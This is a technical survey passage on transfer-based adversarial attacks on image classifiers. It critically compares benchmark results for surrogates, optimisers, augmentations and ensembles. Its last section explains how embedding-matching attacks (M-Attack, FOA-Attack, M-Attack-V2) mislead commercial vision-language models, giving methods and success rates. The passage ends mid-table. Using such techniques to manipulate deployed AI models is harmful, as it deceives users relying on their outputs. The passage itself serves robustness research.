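| Surrogate | Strong back-end alone | With SGM | With LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 52.4 | 49.9 | 53.0 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 55.5 | 39.6 | 93.9 |
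| ConvNeXt-B | 42.5 | 33.5 | 30.8 |
| ViT-B | 42.1 | 39.8 | 53.0 |
| DeiT-B | 48.9 | 40.9 | 49.7 |
| BEiT-B | 42.3 | 37.3 | 54.8 |
| Swin-B | 48.7 | 31.9 | 74.0 |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 67.4 | 61.8 | 89.8 |

SGM helps with every surrogate that has skip connections. Random changes to the image evidently don't have the same effect as weakening the residual modules, which fits the results of DHF and Ghost Networks with DIM. Two methods designed for vision transformers, PNA and SE, also kept their gains on the strong back-end in the main test. SE on DeiT-B was the strongest attack in that test and reduced the victim models' accuracy to 18.61%.

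LinBP makes the attack from EfficientNetV2-M almost ineffective but gives the best result in the table from ConvNeXt-B. With I-FGSM as the back-end, LinBP was slightly worse than the baseline from ConvNeXt-B, at 89.05% against 88.32%. A weak back-end can therefore make a useful method look ineffective, as well as make a redundant one look useful.

### Retrained surrogates on the two back-ends

Li and colleagues tested four methods that retrain a ResNet-50 surrogate. RFA uses light adversarial training, and DRA trains the surrogate's gradient to follow the density of the data. LGV and the Bayesian method draw a different set of weights at each step. In TA-Bench, both draw only once per step, so all the attacks compute the same number of gradients. The table gives the victims' remaining accuracy under attack. The robust victims are three adversarially trained models.

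| Surrogate | I-FGSM | Strong back-end | 15 other victims, strong back-end | Robust victims, strong back-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 87.79 | 35.70 | 52.38 | 94.17 |
| RFA | 47.49 | 43.00 | 62.08 | 86.37 |
| DRA | 48.55 | 51.10 | 68.80 | 88.32 |
| LGV | 74.84 | 31.82 | 50.79 | 93.25 |
| Bayesian method | 63.40 | 27.09 | 47.13 | 92.97 |

RFA and DRA are far ahead with I-FGSM, but with the strong back-end both are worse surrogates than an ordinary ResNet-50. The strong back-end improves attacks from the ResNet-50 by 52 points, from LGV by 43 and from the Bayesian surrogates by 36, but it improves attacks from RFA by only 4 and makes those from DRA 3 points worse.

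RFA's result may come from the trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity that Zhang and colleagues found. Random augmentation also smooths the gradient, by averaging it over the steps of the attack. An attacker who already uses augmentation gains little from RFA's smoothness but is still hindered by its less similar gradients. This explanation is consistent with the results, but Li and colleagues didn't measure gradient similarity.

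On the strong back-end, RFA is a handicap at 8/255 but a clear help at 16/255. At the larger budget, the ordinary ResNet-50 leaves 15.30% accuracy, RFA 9.67%, LGV 10.93% and DRA 14.66%. Adversarially trained surrogates showed the same dependence on budget in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The main tests in the original RFA and DRA papers used 16/255, and Li and colleagues downloaded the retrained networks from those projects, so the retraining had not been tuned for 8/255. Against robust victims, RFA is still the best choice at 8/255.

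When the Bayesian method and LGV each draw one sample per step, the Bayesian method still leads by 11 points on I-FGSM and by 5 on the strong back-end, so extra sampling can't explain its lead here. It leads the ordinary network by 9 points on the nine main victim models and by 5 on the 15 others.

### What the retraining cost, and what another surrogate would give

TA-Bench counts the gradients computed during the attack but not those computed while retraining the surrogate. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so LGV's ten epochs take roughly 12.8 million gradients. Attacking all 5,000 test images for 100 steps takes 0.5 million. LGV's preparation therefore takes about 26 times as many gradients as the whole attack. The Bayesian method computes two gradients per update, so its preparation takes about 51 times as many.

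An attacker could spend the same computation on averaging each step's gradient over dozens of augmented copies. The equal-gradient test suggests that this would help, but TA-Bench doesn't include it for the strong back-end. The preparation takes relatively little computation per image only if the attacker uses the same surrogate for hundreds of thousands of images.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, SGM gets nearly the same result as LGV, 31.97% against 31.82%, and needs no training. Choosing a different surrogate can help more. On the 15 extra victims, an ordinary downloaded ViT-B with the strong back-end leaves 42.13% accuracy, 5 points lower than the Bayesian ResNet-50. Part of this gain probably comes from the surrogate's similarity to the victims, since eight of them are transformers, including a larger ViT, DeiT and BEiT.

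But adversarial examples made on transformers also transfer well to other kinds of model. With SGM, examples from ViT-B left the five convolutional victims with 28% to 37% accuracy, while examples from ResNet-50 left the four transformers with 37% to 48%. Training also matters, since ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but give quite different results as surrogates.

Li and colleagues left retraining newer surrogates to later work. Their results therefore don't show whether the Bayesian method would improve a ViT-B as much as it improves a ResNet-50, or whether it would add anything to SGM on a transformer.

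## The 2026 TransferAttack benchmark: over a hundred attacks in one setting

The 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues covers more than a hundred attacks, compared with about 30 in TA-Bench. It includes BFA, P2FA, AWT and many others published since TA-Bench. Its default back-end is MI-FGSM without augmentation, which is much weaker than TA-Bench's best back-end. Its results therefore show how much each method improves on plain momentum, but are less useful for judging how much the method adds to an already strong attack.

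### The setting and its averages

Every untargeted attack uses the same 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. The surrogate is normally ResNet-50. The victims are seven other undefended models: three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The benchmark also includes five defences: an adversarially trained network, randomised smoothing (which classifies noisy copies of the image) and three methods that try to clean the image first (HGD, NRP and DiffPure).

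The published averages include the surrogate, which most attacks fool nearly every time. Several averages in the table of feature-level attacks also don't match the individual results. For example, FIA's thirteen success rates average 41.0%, but the table gives 38.6%. The averages below are calculated from the individual results and exclude the surrogate.

| Attack | What it changes | Seven undefended victims | Five defences |
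|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Nothing | 19.6 | 24.6 |
| MI-FGSM | Optimiser | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| FIA | Features | 39.4 | 31.8 |
| DIM | Augmentation | 50.9 | 38.1 |
| ILPD | Features | 69.7 | 45.5 |
| BFA | Features | 80.7 | 52.3 |
| AWT | Weights during the attack | 80.9 | 60.5 |
| L2T | Augmentation | 85.5 | 59.2 |
| MEF | Optimiser | 86.7 | 60.3 |
| DRA | Retrained surrogate | 88.2 | 82.3 |
| OPS | Augmentation | 96.5 | 82.0 |

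The success rates against the defences include some images that the models would misclassify anyway. Weak attacks all score about 40% on the adversarially trained model, whether or not they transfer well elsewhere, so the model probably gets nearly that many images wrong without any attack. MEF's effect on this model is therefore much smaller than its 47.6% suggests.

### Feature-level attacks

The next table splits the undefended victims by type. DIM is included because it is a cheap alternative that leaves the features alone.

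| Attack | Three convolutional victims | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| DIM | 64.8 | 40.5 |
| ILA++ | 48.2 | 16.7 |
| ILA | 55.6 | 25.1 |
| NAA | 52.8 | 31.2 |
| FIA | 59.1 | 24.7 |
| FMAA | 71.1 | 38.6 |
| RPA | 82.7 | 52.2 |
| ILPD | 81.8 | 60.6 |
| P2FA | 93.2 | 69.5 |
| BFA | 90.4 | 73.5 |

In the benchmark, ILA, FIA and NAA all do worse than DIM, which needs only one gradient per step. In the original FIA paper, where every victim model was convolutional, FIA beat MI-FGSM by 12 to 37 points. In the benchmark, FIA beats MI-FGSM by about 10 points on convolutional victims and 2 on transformers.

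ILA++ does worse than MI-FGSM, which is surprising because ILA++ added 20 to 35 points to its baselines in the original experiments. Those experiments ran it for 100 iterations, so the benchmark's ten steps may be too few. The implementation may also be faulty. *TransferAttack*, by Wang, Yin and colleagues, describes an earlier, undated edition of the benchmark that used ResNet-18 as the default surrogate. In that edition, ILA++ fooled ResNet-18 itself only 51.5% of the time.

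The later importance attacks do much better. RPA uses the same loss as FIA and changes only how it masks the images used to compute the weights, yet it scores 26 points higher than FIA across the seven victims. BFA computes its weights from images along the path of an iterative attack instead of from masked copies. It also treats positive and negative weights differently, to suppress features that only the surrogate uses and strengthen those that other models should share. P2FA, which was presented as an improvement on the earlier attacks, does better than BFA on convolutional victims but worse on transformers and defences. Overall, the two differ by about one point, which is a small difference on 1,000 images.

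These results are some evidence that FIA and its successors gain from attacking features, not only from averaging over masked images. The augmentation method MaskBlock masks one block of the image after another and accumulates the gradients of the ordinary classification loss. It averages 39.9% on the seven victims, against 65.3% for RPA. If only masking mattered, the two should be closer, though MaskBlock's masks are less varied than RPA's, which may explain part of the gap. TA-Bench's results pointed the other way, but it didn't include RPA or BFA.

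### PGN, MEF and flatness around the image

The best optimiser-based attacks look for an adversarial image around which the loss stays high. In *Transferability Bound Theory* (2024), Fan, Li and colleagues examine the theory behind what they call a prevailing belief that such flat examples transfer better. The benchmark offers an empirical check on this belief because several of its attacks seek flat examples in different ways.

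PGN, on which AWT is built, subtracts the length of the gradient from the loss. It maximises $\mathcal{L}(x) - \lambda\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)\|$, which favours points where the loss is both high and nearly level. The gradient of this objective involves the matrix of second derivatives $H$, which is too large to compute. Let $g$ be the gradient at $x$ and $v = g/\|g\|$ its direction. The required product can then come from a second gradient $g^-$, taken a short distance $r$ behind the image, at $x - rv$:

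$$g - \lambda H v \approx g - \frac{\lambda}{r}(g - g^-) = \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{r}\right) g + \frac{\lambda}{r}\, g^-$$

So the penalty amounts to a weighted average of two ordinary gradients. If one pixel has gradients of 3 and −1 at the two points and another has 2 and 2, equal weights give averages of 1 and 2. The second pixel now counts for more because its gradient is the same at both points.

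PGN does this at each of its 20 random points near the image. The table compares PGN with attacks that use only some of its parts. The gradient counts follow from each attack's original settings or formula.

| Attack | Gradients it combines | Gradients per step | Seven undefended victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | At the image | 1 | 34.3 |
| IE-FGSM | At the image and one step ahead | 2 | 42.1 |
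| GNP | At the image and one other point, to penalise the gradient's length | 2 | 42.7 |
| Variance tuning | At the image, corrected by 20 random neighbours | 21 | 54.6 |
| GRA | At the image, corrected by random neighbours | Several | 71.7 |
| PGN | PGN's penalty at 20 random neighbours | 40 | 75.7 |

GNP uses the same kind of penalty as PGN but without the random neighbours, and does no better than IE-FGSM, which has no flatness penalty and averages two gradients. GRA uses the neighbours without the penalty and comes within 4 points of PGN. Most of PGN's gain therefore seems to come from sampling around the image, with little added by penalising the gradient's length. Flatness may still be why sampling helps, since an attack that raises the average loss over a neighbourhood also avoids narrow peaks.

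MEF, from the 2024 paper on maximin expected flatness, goes further by looking for bad neighbourhoods. An older attack, RAP, has the simplest version of this idea:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} \mathcal{L}(f(x^{adv} + n), y)$$

RAP searches for the small shift $n$ that lowers the loss most, then changes the image to raise the loss at that shifted point. For example, it would select for an image whose loss falls from 6 to 5 at the worst point nearby over one whose loss falls from 9 to 2. MEF keeps this two-level structure but samples the neighbourhood, choosing points that approximate its worst parts. It reuses gradients from the outer problem in the inner search to save computation.

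RAP averages 58.4% on the seven victims, and MEF averages 86.7%, the highest of the optimiser-based attacks and 6 points above BFA. MEF is also more convenient than BFA because it doesn't require choosing a layer or modifying the surrogate.

### OPS and the number of gradients

OPS (operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation) has the highest average success rate on the seven undefended victims. It fools ViT 90.6% of the time, where BFA reaches 52.7%. It applies image transformations to the surrogate's input and adds random perturbations to the adversarial image. With $M$ transformations $T_m$ and $N$ perturbations $u_n$, an average over all combinations would be

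$$\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_x \mathcal{L}\left(f(T_m(x^{adv} + u_n)), y\right)$$

A transformation followed by the surrogate is itself a classifier, $f \circ T_m$, so this is also an ensemble attack on $M$ variants of one model. OPS creates these variants by transforming the input, without any training, whereas Ghost Networks and LGV change the model's activations or weights.

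With ten transformations and ten perturbations, for instance, each step of OPS would take 100 gradients, compared with one for MI-FGSM. The benchmark's paper doesn't list the number of gradients for OPS, MEF or any other attack, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many recent methods improve transferability by computing extra gradients, and recommend that future papers report how much computation their attacks use. Without those numbers, we can't tell how much of OPS's 46-point lead over DIM comes from better transformations and how much from using more of them.

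Comparing DIM with DEM suggests that the number of image copies an attack uses, though only a setting, matters more here than many of the published ideas. DIM uses one resized copy of the image, while DEM averages gradients over several, with nearly the same transformation. DIM scores 50.9% and DEM scores 76.4%. Wang and colleagues note that some later augmentation methods also use several copies yet don't beat DEM.

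The same problem affects the optimiser-based attacks. Ten of the 21 methods listed after variance tuning have lower published averages than it does, and Wang and colleagues see such results as a sign that the original papers made unfair comparisons. But the benchmark's own comparison is unfair to at least one of the ten, IE-FGSM, which scores 12 points below variance tuning while computing about a tenth as many gradients.

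TA-Bench's strong back-end uses augmentation and computes one gradient per step. Run for 100 steps from ResNet-50 at 16/255, it reached about 85% success on TA-Bench's nine victims. PGN computes 400 gradients over ten steps and reaches 76% in the 2026 benchmark. The victims and images differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an attacker who can compute a few hundred gradients per image shouldn't assume that ten steps with many gradients each are the best use of them.

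### Comparing attacks from different categories

Wang and colleagues warn against ranking attacks across their six categories, because the methods aren't mutually exclusive. For example, an attacker could run BFA's loss on transformed images with MEF's optimiser. BFA trails MEF by 6 points, but that doesn't mean an attacker should drop BFA, since the two might work better together.

The warning is sound, but keeping to one category doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Wang and colleagues class AWT as a model-related attack, alongside SGM and LinBP. AWT beats SGM by 34 points, but it is built on PGN and computes 42 gradients per step, while SGM computes one, as MI-FGSM does. Comparing AWT with PGN is more informative, even though they are in different categories. AWT leads by 5 points, which is about what weight tuning contributes and agrees with the gains of 1 to 9 points in the original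 experiments.

It is better to compare methods from different categories on the same back-end, as Li and colleagues did in TA-Bench, where most feature-level attacks lost their lead. Wang and colleagues recommend studying how attacks combine but do not test combinations themselves, so their tables don't show whether BFA would keep any of its gain when combined with OPS's transformations or lose it, as FIA did.

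The choice of surrogate can also reverse a ranking within a category. The next table compares the current results with those of the earlier edition on the four transformers that both include. The two editions used different images as well as different surrogates. BPA replaces the hard derivatives of the surrogate's non-linear layers with smoother ones.

| Attack | From ResNet-18, earlier edition | From ResNet-50, 2026 |
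|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 29.3 | 22.8 |
| FIA | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| NAA | 39.8 | 31.2 |
| DHF | 49.2 | 40.5 |
| BPA | 42.0 | 58.0 |
| PGN | 49.5 | 67.3 |

DHF beats BPA by 7 points in one edition of the benchmark and loses to it by 17 in the other. FIA is a disadvantage with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a slight advantage with ResNet-50. A ten-point lead for one attack over another on a single surrogate is therefore weak evidence that it will also do better on a different surrogate.

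### Ensembles: plain averaging holds up

The ensemble attacks are supposed to use ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together as surrogates, which leaves the four transformers as the only undefended target models not used to craft the examples.

| Attack | Published average, thirteen models | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 66.8 | 54.4 |
| SVRE | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| AdaEA | 67.1 | 54.1 |
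| SMER | 65.3 | 55.3 |
| CWA | 59.7 | 39.7 |
| Ghost Networks | 43.9 | 24.7 |
| LGV | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Bayesian method | 74.1 | 71.0 |

The results of Wang and colleagues don't support their conclusion that equal weights are suboptimal and that SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER outperform a plain ensemble. AdaEA leads by a negligible 0.3 points in the published average and not at all on the transformers. SMER leads there by about a point, while CWA is 15 points behind. SVRE gains nothing, even though its trial steps require many extra gradients. For attacks that also query the victim, Brau and colleagues likewise found the plain average hard to beat.

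These methods may still help in other settings. AdaEA had its largest gains when the surrogates included both convolutional networks and transformers, but all four surrogates here are convolutional. In the earlier edition of the benchmark, SVRE beat plain averaging by 2 points on the transformers. CWA might need more than ten steps, since it fooled its ResNet-50 surrogate only 87.1% of the time, compared with 99.4% for plain averaging. The scaling study in which CWA did well used 40 iterations and added frequency augmentation.

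The last three rows probably don't come from the four-network ensemble. An attack computed on all four networks should fool each of them almost every time, as plain averaging does. Ghost Networks fool ResNet-50 99.3% of the time but Inception-v3 only 51.6%, which suggests that the attack was computed on ResNet-50 alone. LGV's 80.6% on Inception-v3 suggests the same, and the scripts in LGV's code repository, *lgv geometric transferability*, collect its ImageNet weights from ResNet-50 training runs. The Bayesian method fools all four networks at least 96.5% of the time, so its results fit either setup, but it was also originally built on a fine-tuned ResNet-50.

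Ghost Networks' place at the bottom is therefore misleading. They may have done poorly because they used one surrogate while the other methods used four, which would account for the result without Wang and colleagues' explanation that variants of a single model are too alike. Their 9.9% success rate on Swin also looks doubtful, because it is far below plain MI-FGSM's 28.1%, even though they beat MI-FGSM on every other transformer.

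If the Bayesian method used only ResNet-50, its result is more impressive than its place in the table suggests, because it beats an ensemble of four networks by 17 points on transformers. It would average 82.8% on the seven undefended victims of the single-surrogate tests, close to BFA and AWT, while LGV would average 64.6%. The Bayesian method would therefore lead LGV by 18 points here, compared with 19 in its own paper and 5 on TA-Bench's strong back-end.

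Adding three convolutional surrogates to MI-FGSM raises its success rate on the transformers from 22.8% to 54.4%. With a single ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MEF reaches 81.6% and OPS reaches 94.8%. More surrogates help, but an attacker can gain more by improving the optimiser or augmentation on one.

### Why DRA leads here and trails in TA-Bench

DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate to follow the density of natural images, ranks second to OPS on undefended victims. But in TA-Bench, with the strong back-end and a budget of 8/255, its fine-tuned surrogate did much worse than an ordinary ResNet-50. The next table compares the two benchmarks, with TA-Bench's remaining accuracies converted to success rates.

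| Benchmark, back-end and budget | Ordinary ResNet-50 | DRA |
|---|---|---|
| TA-Bench, I-FGSM, 8/255 | 12.2 | 51.5 |
| TA-Bench, strong back-end, 8/255 | 64.3 | 48.9 |
| TA-Bench, strong back-end, 16/255 | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| 2026 benchmark, MI-FGSM, 16/255 | 34.3 | 88.2 |

The two benchmarks' results are compatible. DRA makes a large difference when the back-end has no augmentation, in both benchmarks and at both budgets. With a strong back-end, the ordinary network matches DRA at 16/255 and does much better than DRA at 8/255. The 2026 benchmark combines the two conditions that favour DRA, a weak back-end and a large budget.

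DRA's score is thus about the same as what good augmentation gets from an ordinary network, and MEF's 86.7% is consistent with this. DRA takes much more preparation, since fine-tuning its ResNet-50 took 160 GPU hours. The benchmark doesn't test whether running MEF or OPS on DRA's surrogate would combine their gains. In TA-Bench, the strong back-end made attacks from DRA slightly worse at 8/255, so the gains may not combine.

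Differences in starting weights may also exaggerate the lead of DRA and other retrained surrogates. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer ResNet weights, which were trained with heavier augmentation. That augmentation may make them worse surrogates, as CutMix did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. If the benchmark's ordinary ResNet-50 uses the newer weights and DRA's fine-tuning began from older ones, part of the gap between 34% and 88% comes from the starting weights.

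DRA helps against defended victims in both benchmarks. In the 2026 benchmark, it fools the adversarially trained network 70.8% of the time and randomised smoothing 85.7%, both higher than any other attack. Against three robust victims in TA-Bench, it doubled the ordinary network's success rate even on the strong back-end, though only from 6% to 12% at the smaller budget. An attacker therefore has more reason to use DRA against a robust victim than against an ordinary one.

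### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks ran for 300 iterations at the same budget. Their averages again cover the seven undefended victim models and exclude the ResNet-50 surrogate. FFT fine-tunes a finished adversarial image in feature space, and the Everywhere attack is designed to insert the target class into many regions of the image at once.

| Attack | Seven undefended victims |
|---|---|
| ILPD | 0.8 |
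| BFA | 3.7 |
| FFT | 9.2 |
| Logit | 14.6 |
| ODI | 21.9 |
| CFM | 47.6 |
| Everywhere | 54.0 |
| L2T | 77.6 |

BFA, the best untargeted feature-level attack, rarely succeeds when the attacker chooses the label. Suppressing the correct class's features is enough to cause some error, but it doesn't strengthen the features of the target class. ILPD's targeted attacks fooled even the surrogate model only 14.2% of the time, so ILPD may need different settings for them.

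CFM is by far the best of the targeted methods that change the loss or features. It leads ODI by 26 points, compared with 6 in its own paper with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The lead also depends on the surrogate. In the earlier edition of the benchmark, which used ResNet-18 and partly different victims, ODI was ahead, 32.0% to 31.0%. CFM's original experiments always combined it with random resizing, and Wang and colleagues give such settings only in their code, so it is unclear how much of CFM's advantage over Logit comes from mixing features.

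L2T, which searches for the best combination of image transformations at each step, beats CFM by 30 points although it was designed for untargeted attacks. Its results don't fit two claims by Wang and colleagues, that methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better than untargeted ones and that Everywhere is the best of the augmentation methods. CFM and L2T change different parts of the attack, so an attacker could use both.

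The targeted ensemble results are much harder to interpret. Averaging four surrogates produced the target label on the four transformers less than 1% of the time, while the Bayesian method did so 41% of the time. But SVRE succeeded only 9.2% of the time on its own ResNet-50 surrogate, and AdaEA only 0.5% on VGG-16. Attacks that still fail on their own surrogates after 300 iterations were probably run with unsuitable settings.

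HGD offers little protection against the stronger targeted attacks: CFM still succeeds against it 54.2% of the time and L2T 86.8%. The other four defences stop almost all of these attacks. On the adversarially trained network, CFM succeeds 0.2% of the time, and no attack exceeds 0.3% except OPS, which is listed at 45.2%. That is higher than the rate listed for OPS on any of the seven undefended victims, where its listed average is 23.7%. This result is unusual enough to need an independent check before anyone relies on it.

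### Equal budgets and visible changes

The benchmark gives every attack the same $\epsilon$ but doesn't measure how visible the changes are. This budget limits only the largest change to any pixel, so two perturbations within it can differ greatly in total size and in how much they form patterns a viewer would notice.

This difference depends on the attack because each step uses only the gradient's sign. With ten steps of 1.6 brightness levels, a pixel changes by the full 16 levels only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. A pixel whose sign is positive seven times and negative three times changes by only 6.4 levels. If half the pixels change by 16 levels and half by 6.4, the root-mean-square change is 12.2 levels. An attack that averages many gradients or adds momentum tends to have steadier signs, so it can change the image more within the same $\epsilon$. Some of its higher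 success may come from this larger change instead of a better direction.

The same applies to the old question of why FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM (28.5% against 19.6% on the seven victims). FGSM moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full 16 levels in one step, or as far as the valid brightness range allows, while I-FGSM leaves many pixels short of the limit. The two perturbations therefore differ in size, although overfitting to the surrogate may still explain most of the gap.

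Limiting the perturbation's overall length can change which attack looks better. In TA-Bench, it did so for ILA++ but not for variance tuning, IR or TAIG.

A ranking by success rate alone does not reflect how visible an attack's changes are. DiffAttack uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make its changes look natural. Its published average success rate is 48.2%, well below the 69.6% and 75.1% of two other generator-based attacks, CDTP and LTP. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to DiffAttack prioritizing imperceptibility, but report no measure of how much less visible its changes are. Comparing attacks at equal visibility would require such a measure, and would probably narrow some of the gaps at 16/255, where even untrained viewers may notice the perturbation.

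## Feature attacks with several image encoders against vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image, usually with a question, and answers in text. Recent transfer attacks on these models combine the feature-level and parameter-level families by computing a feature-level loss on several public image encoders at once. Wang, Ge and colleagues did not test this kind of combination in their classifier benchmark.

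### Why the loss compares embeddings

A model that writes descriptions has no fixed list of classes, so the attacker can't use a classification loss. The attacker also can't compute how likely a commercial model is to write a given sentence, because its weights are hidden. But such models generally contain an image encoder, which turns the image into vectors that the language model takes as input, and good image encoders are publicly available.

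The usual surrogate is CLIP, whose image and text encoders give a picture and its caption similar vectors, called embeddings. The attacker chooses a target image and changes the clean image until its embedding is close to the target's. If the victim's encoder represents images in a similar way, its language model receives features similar to the target's and describes the target.

The target can also be a sentence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which introduced AttackVLM, compared matching the sentence's embedding with matching the embedding of an image generated from the sentence. Matching the sentence's embedding gave higher similarity to the sentence on the surrogate, but the image target worked better on other models, and later attacks adopted it.

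With $K$ encoders $f_k$, these attacks maximise

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\left(f_k(T(x^{adv})),\ f_k(T'(x^{tar}))\right)$$

where $x^{tar}$ is the target image and $T$ and $T'$ are image transformations such as random crops. ILA extends a feature change that an earlier attack made, while this loss takes its direction from another image.

### M-Attack and its scoring

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack. At each step, the attack takes a random crop of the adversarial image, enlarges it to full size and moves the crop's embedding towards that of the target image or a crop of the target. The surrogates are three CLIP image encoders with patch sizes of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. The main test used 100 images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 300 steps.

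The victim model describes the adversarial image and the target image, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack succeeds if the rating is above 0.3. M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images with GPT-4o, 78% with Gemini 2.0 and 29% with Claude 3.5. The best earlier attack, AnyAttack, which trains a generator to produce the perturbations, succeeded on 42%, 48% and 23%, respectively.

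The 0.3 threshold is lenient, since the judge's instructions describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar". In a larger test on 1,000 images, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4% at 0.5 and 39.9% at 0.7, so more than a quarter of the successes at 0.3 scored below 0.5. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack was slightly ahead of M-Attack at 0.3 (21.1% against 19.4%) and slightly behind at 0.5.

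Li, Zhao and colleagues also labelled each target image with several keywords and used GPT-4o to check for them in the victim model's description. With GPT-4o as the victim, M-Attack produced descriptions containing at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of images, but all of them for only 13%. The 82% includes some chance matches. AttackVLM scored 8% at the same one-quarter threshold with budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, as one would expect if its perturbations had no effect on the score.

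M-Attack's success rate depends strongly on the perturbation budget. It fell to 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini 2.0 and 5% on Claude 3.5 at 8/255, and to 26%, 11% and 1% at 4/255.

### Cropping and the choice of encoders

All versions of M-Attack use an embedding loss, so its ablations compare additions to that loss. Most attacks failed when the attacker did not crop the adversarial image, but cropping the target made only a marginal difference. Rotations and shifts, which also change what part of the image each encoder receives, worked reasonably well in place of crops, while random colour changes did not.

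Matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the worst transfer, the same kind of overfitting that makes I-FGSM transfer worse than FGSM. M-Attack therefore works because of an input augmentation. The optimiser seems to matter less. Replacing I-FGSM with MI-FGSM barely changed success on GPT-4o, but raised it from 78% to 91% on Gemini 2.0 and lowered it from 29% to 20% on Claude 3.5.

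Using one encoder instead of three cut success by about 40%. The next table shows the results when Li, Zhao and colleagues removed one encoder at a time. The full version's 26% on Claude 3.5 differs from its result in the main test because that test used a different step size for this model.

| Encoders | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95 | 78 | 26 |
| Without the 14-pixel encoder | 66 | 39 | 17 |
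| Without the 16-pixel encoder | 85 | 76 | 17 |
| Without the 32-pixel encoder | 91 | 81 | 3 |

Attacks on Claude 3.5 depended almost entirely on the encoder with the largest patches, but that encoder made little difference against the other two victim models. This looks more like the similarity effect in *TransferBench* than a benefit from using more surrogates. However, the encoders also differ in size and training data, and the makers of these commercial models don't disclose which encoders they use.

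Li, Zhao and colleagues compared M-Attack with earlier attacks that used different encoders. They ran each rival ensemble attack with the models from its original paper, and AttackVLM with one encoder at a time. M-Attack's lead therefore reflects both its cropping and its different set of encoders.

### FOA-Attack: matching the patches too

CLIP's transformer encoders produce one vector for each patch and one that summarises the whole image. M-Attack uses only the summary vector. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss on the patch vectors. Its method, FOA-Attack, groups each image's patch vectors into a few clusters, then pairs the adversarial image's clusters with the target's so that the total distance is as small as possible. For example, if the first adversarial cluster is at distances of 0.1 and 0.8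 from the target's two clusters, and the second is at 0.7 and 0.2, pairing first with first and second with second gives a total of 0.3, while the opposite pairing gives 1.5. The attack uses a softened version of this pairing and changes the adversarial image to reduce the total distance.

FOA-Attack also gives more weight to encoders whose loss is falling slowly. If the losses of three encoders are 0.90, 0.99 and 1.00 times their previous values, their weights are 0.94, 1.03 and 1.04, which is close to plain averaging. Each step uses a new crop, so the loss may change because the crop is easier or harder rather than because the attack is progressing.

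This comparison is better matched than the one in the M-Attack paper because both attacks used the same three encoders, cropping, budget and number of steps. On 1,000 images, with the stricter threshold of 0.5, FOA-Attack raised the success rate from 60.3% to 75.1% on GPT-4o, from 44.8% to 53.4% on Gemini 2.0 and from 6.0% to 11.9% on Claude 3.5.

FOA-Attack had more attempts than M-Attack, though, because it tries again with more clusters when an attack fails. On 100 images, M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o 73% of the time, FOA-Attack with a single attempt 76%, and FOA-Attack with a second attempt 81%. Five of the 8 points separating the two methods came from the retry, which also nearly doubled the running time. M-Attack draws new crops on every run, so it might also have gained from a second attempt. If the attacker learns of the failure from the victim model, the retry is a form of query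 attack.

Jia and colleagues removed each component from the full attack in turn. On GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 81% to 76% without the patch loss, to 78% without the summary loss and to 79% without the adaptive weights. The test used only 100 images, so differences of 2 or 3 points are too small to interpret.

The two papers disagree far more about AttackVLM than about either new attack. With the 14-pixel encoder, a budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.3, Li, Zhao and colleagues measured 2% success on GPT-4o, while Jia and colleagues measured 69.9%. If the second figure is right, plain embedding matching on one well-chosen encoder achieves most of M-Attack's success rate, which was 86.8% in the same test. But Jia and colleagues list a loose keyword score of only 7% for the same attack and encoder. All their keyword scores for earlier attacks on GPT-4o are identical to those in the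 M-Attack paper, so they may have copied these instead of measuring them again. This conflict makes it uncertain how much cropping and ensembles improve on the simplest embedding attack.

### M-Attack-V2 and the 2026 models

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to M-Attack, found that gradients from successive crops were almost perpendicular, even when the crops overlapped heavily. The paper attributes this mainly to the patch grid, because shifting a crop slightly puts different pixels in every patch, which changes the transformer's attention and therefore the whole gradient. A ResNet-50's gradients stayed much more consistent across crops.

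M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten crops at each step, which cuts the variance of the gradient to a tenth if the crops are drawn independently. The attack also aims at a few images similar to the target, adds momentum and uses four CLIP encoders. The table gives success rates on 100 pairs of images, with a budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.3. MPCAttack, a rival attack, adds two encoders from outside the CLIP family, and the last row shows results for M-Attack-V2 with the same two added.

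| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, 14-pixel encoder | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AnyAttack | 28 | 19 | 31 |
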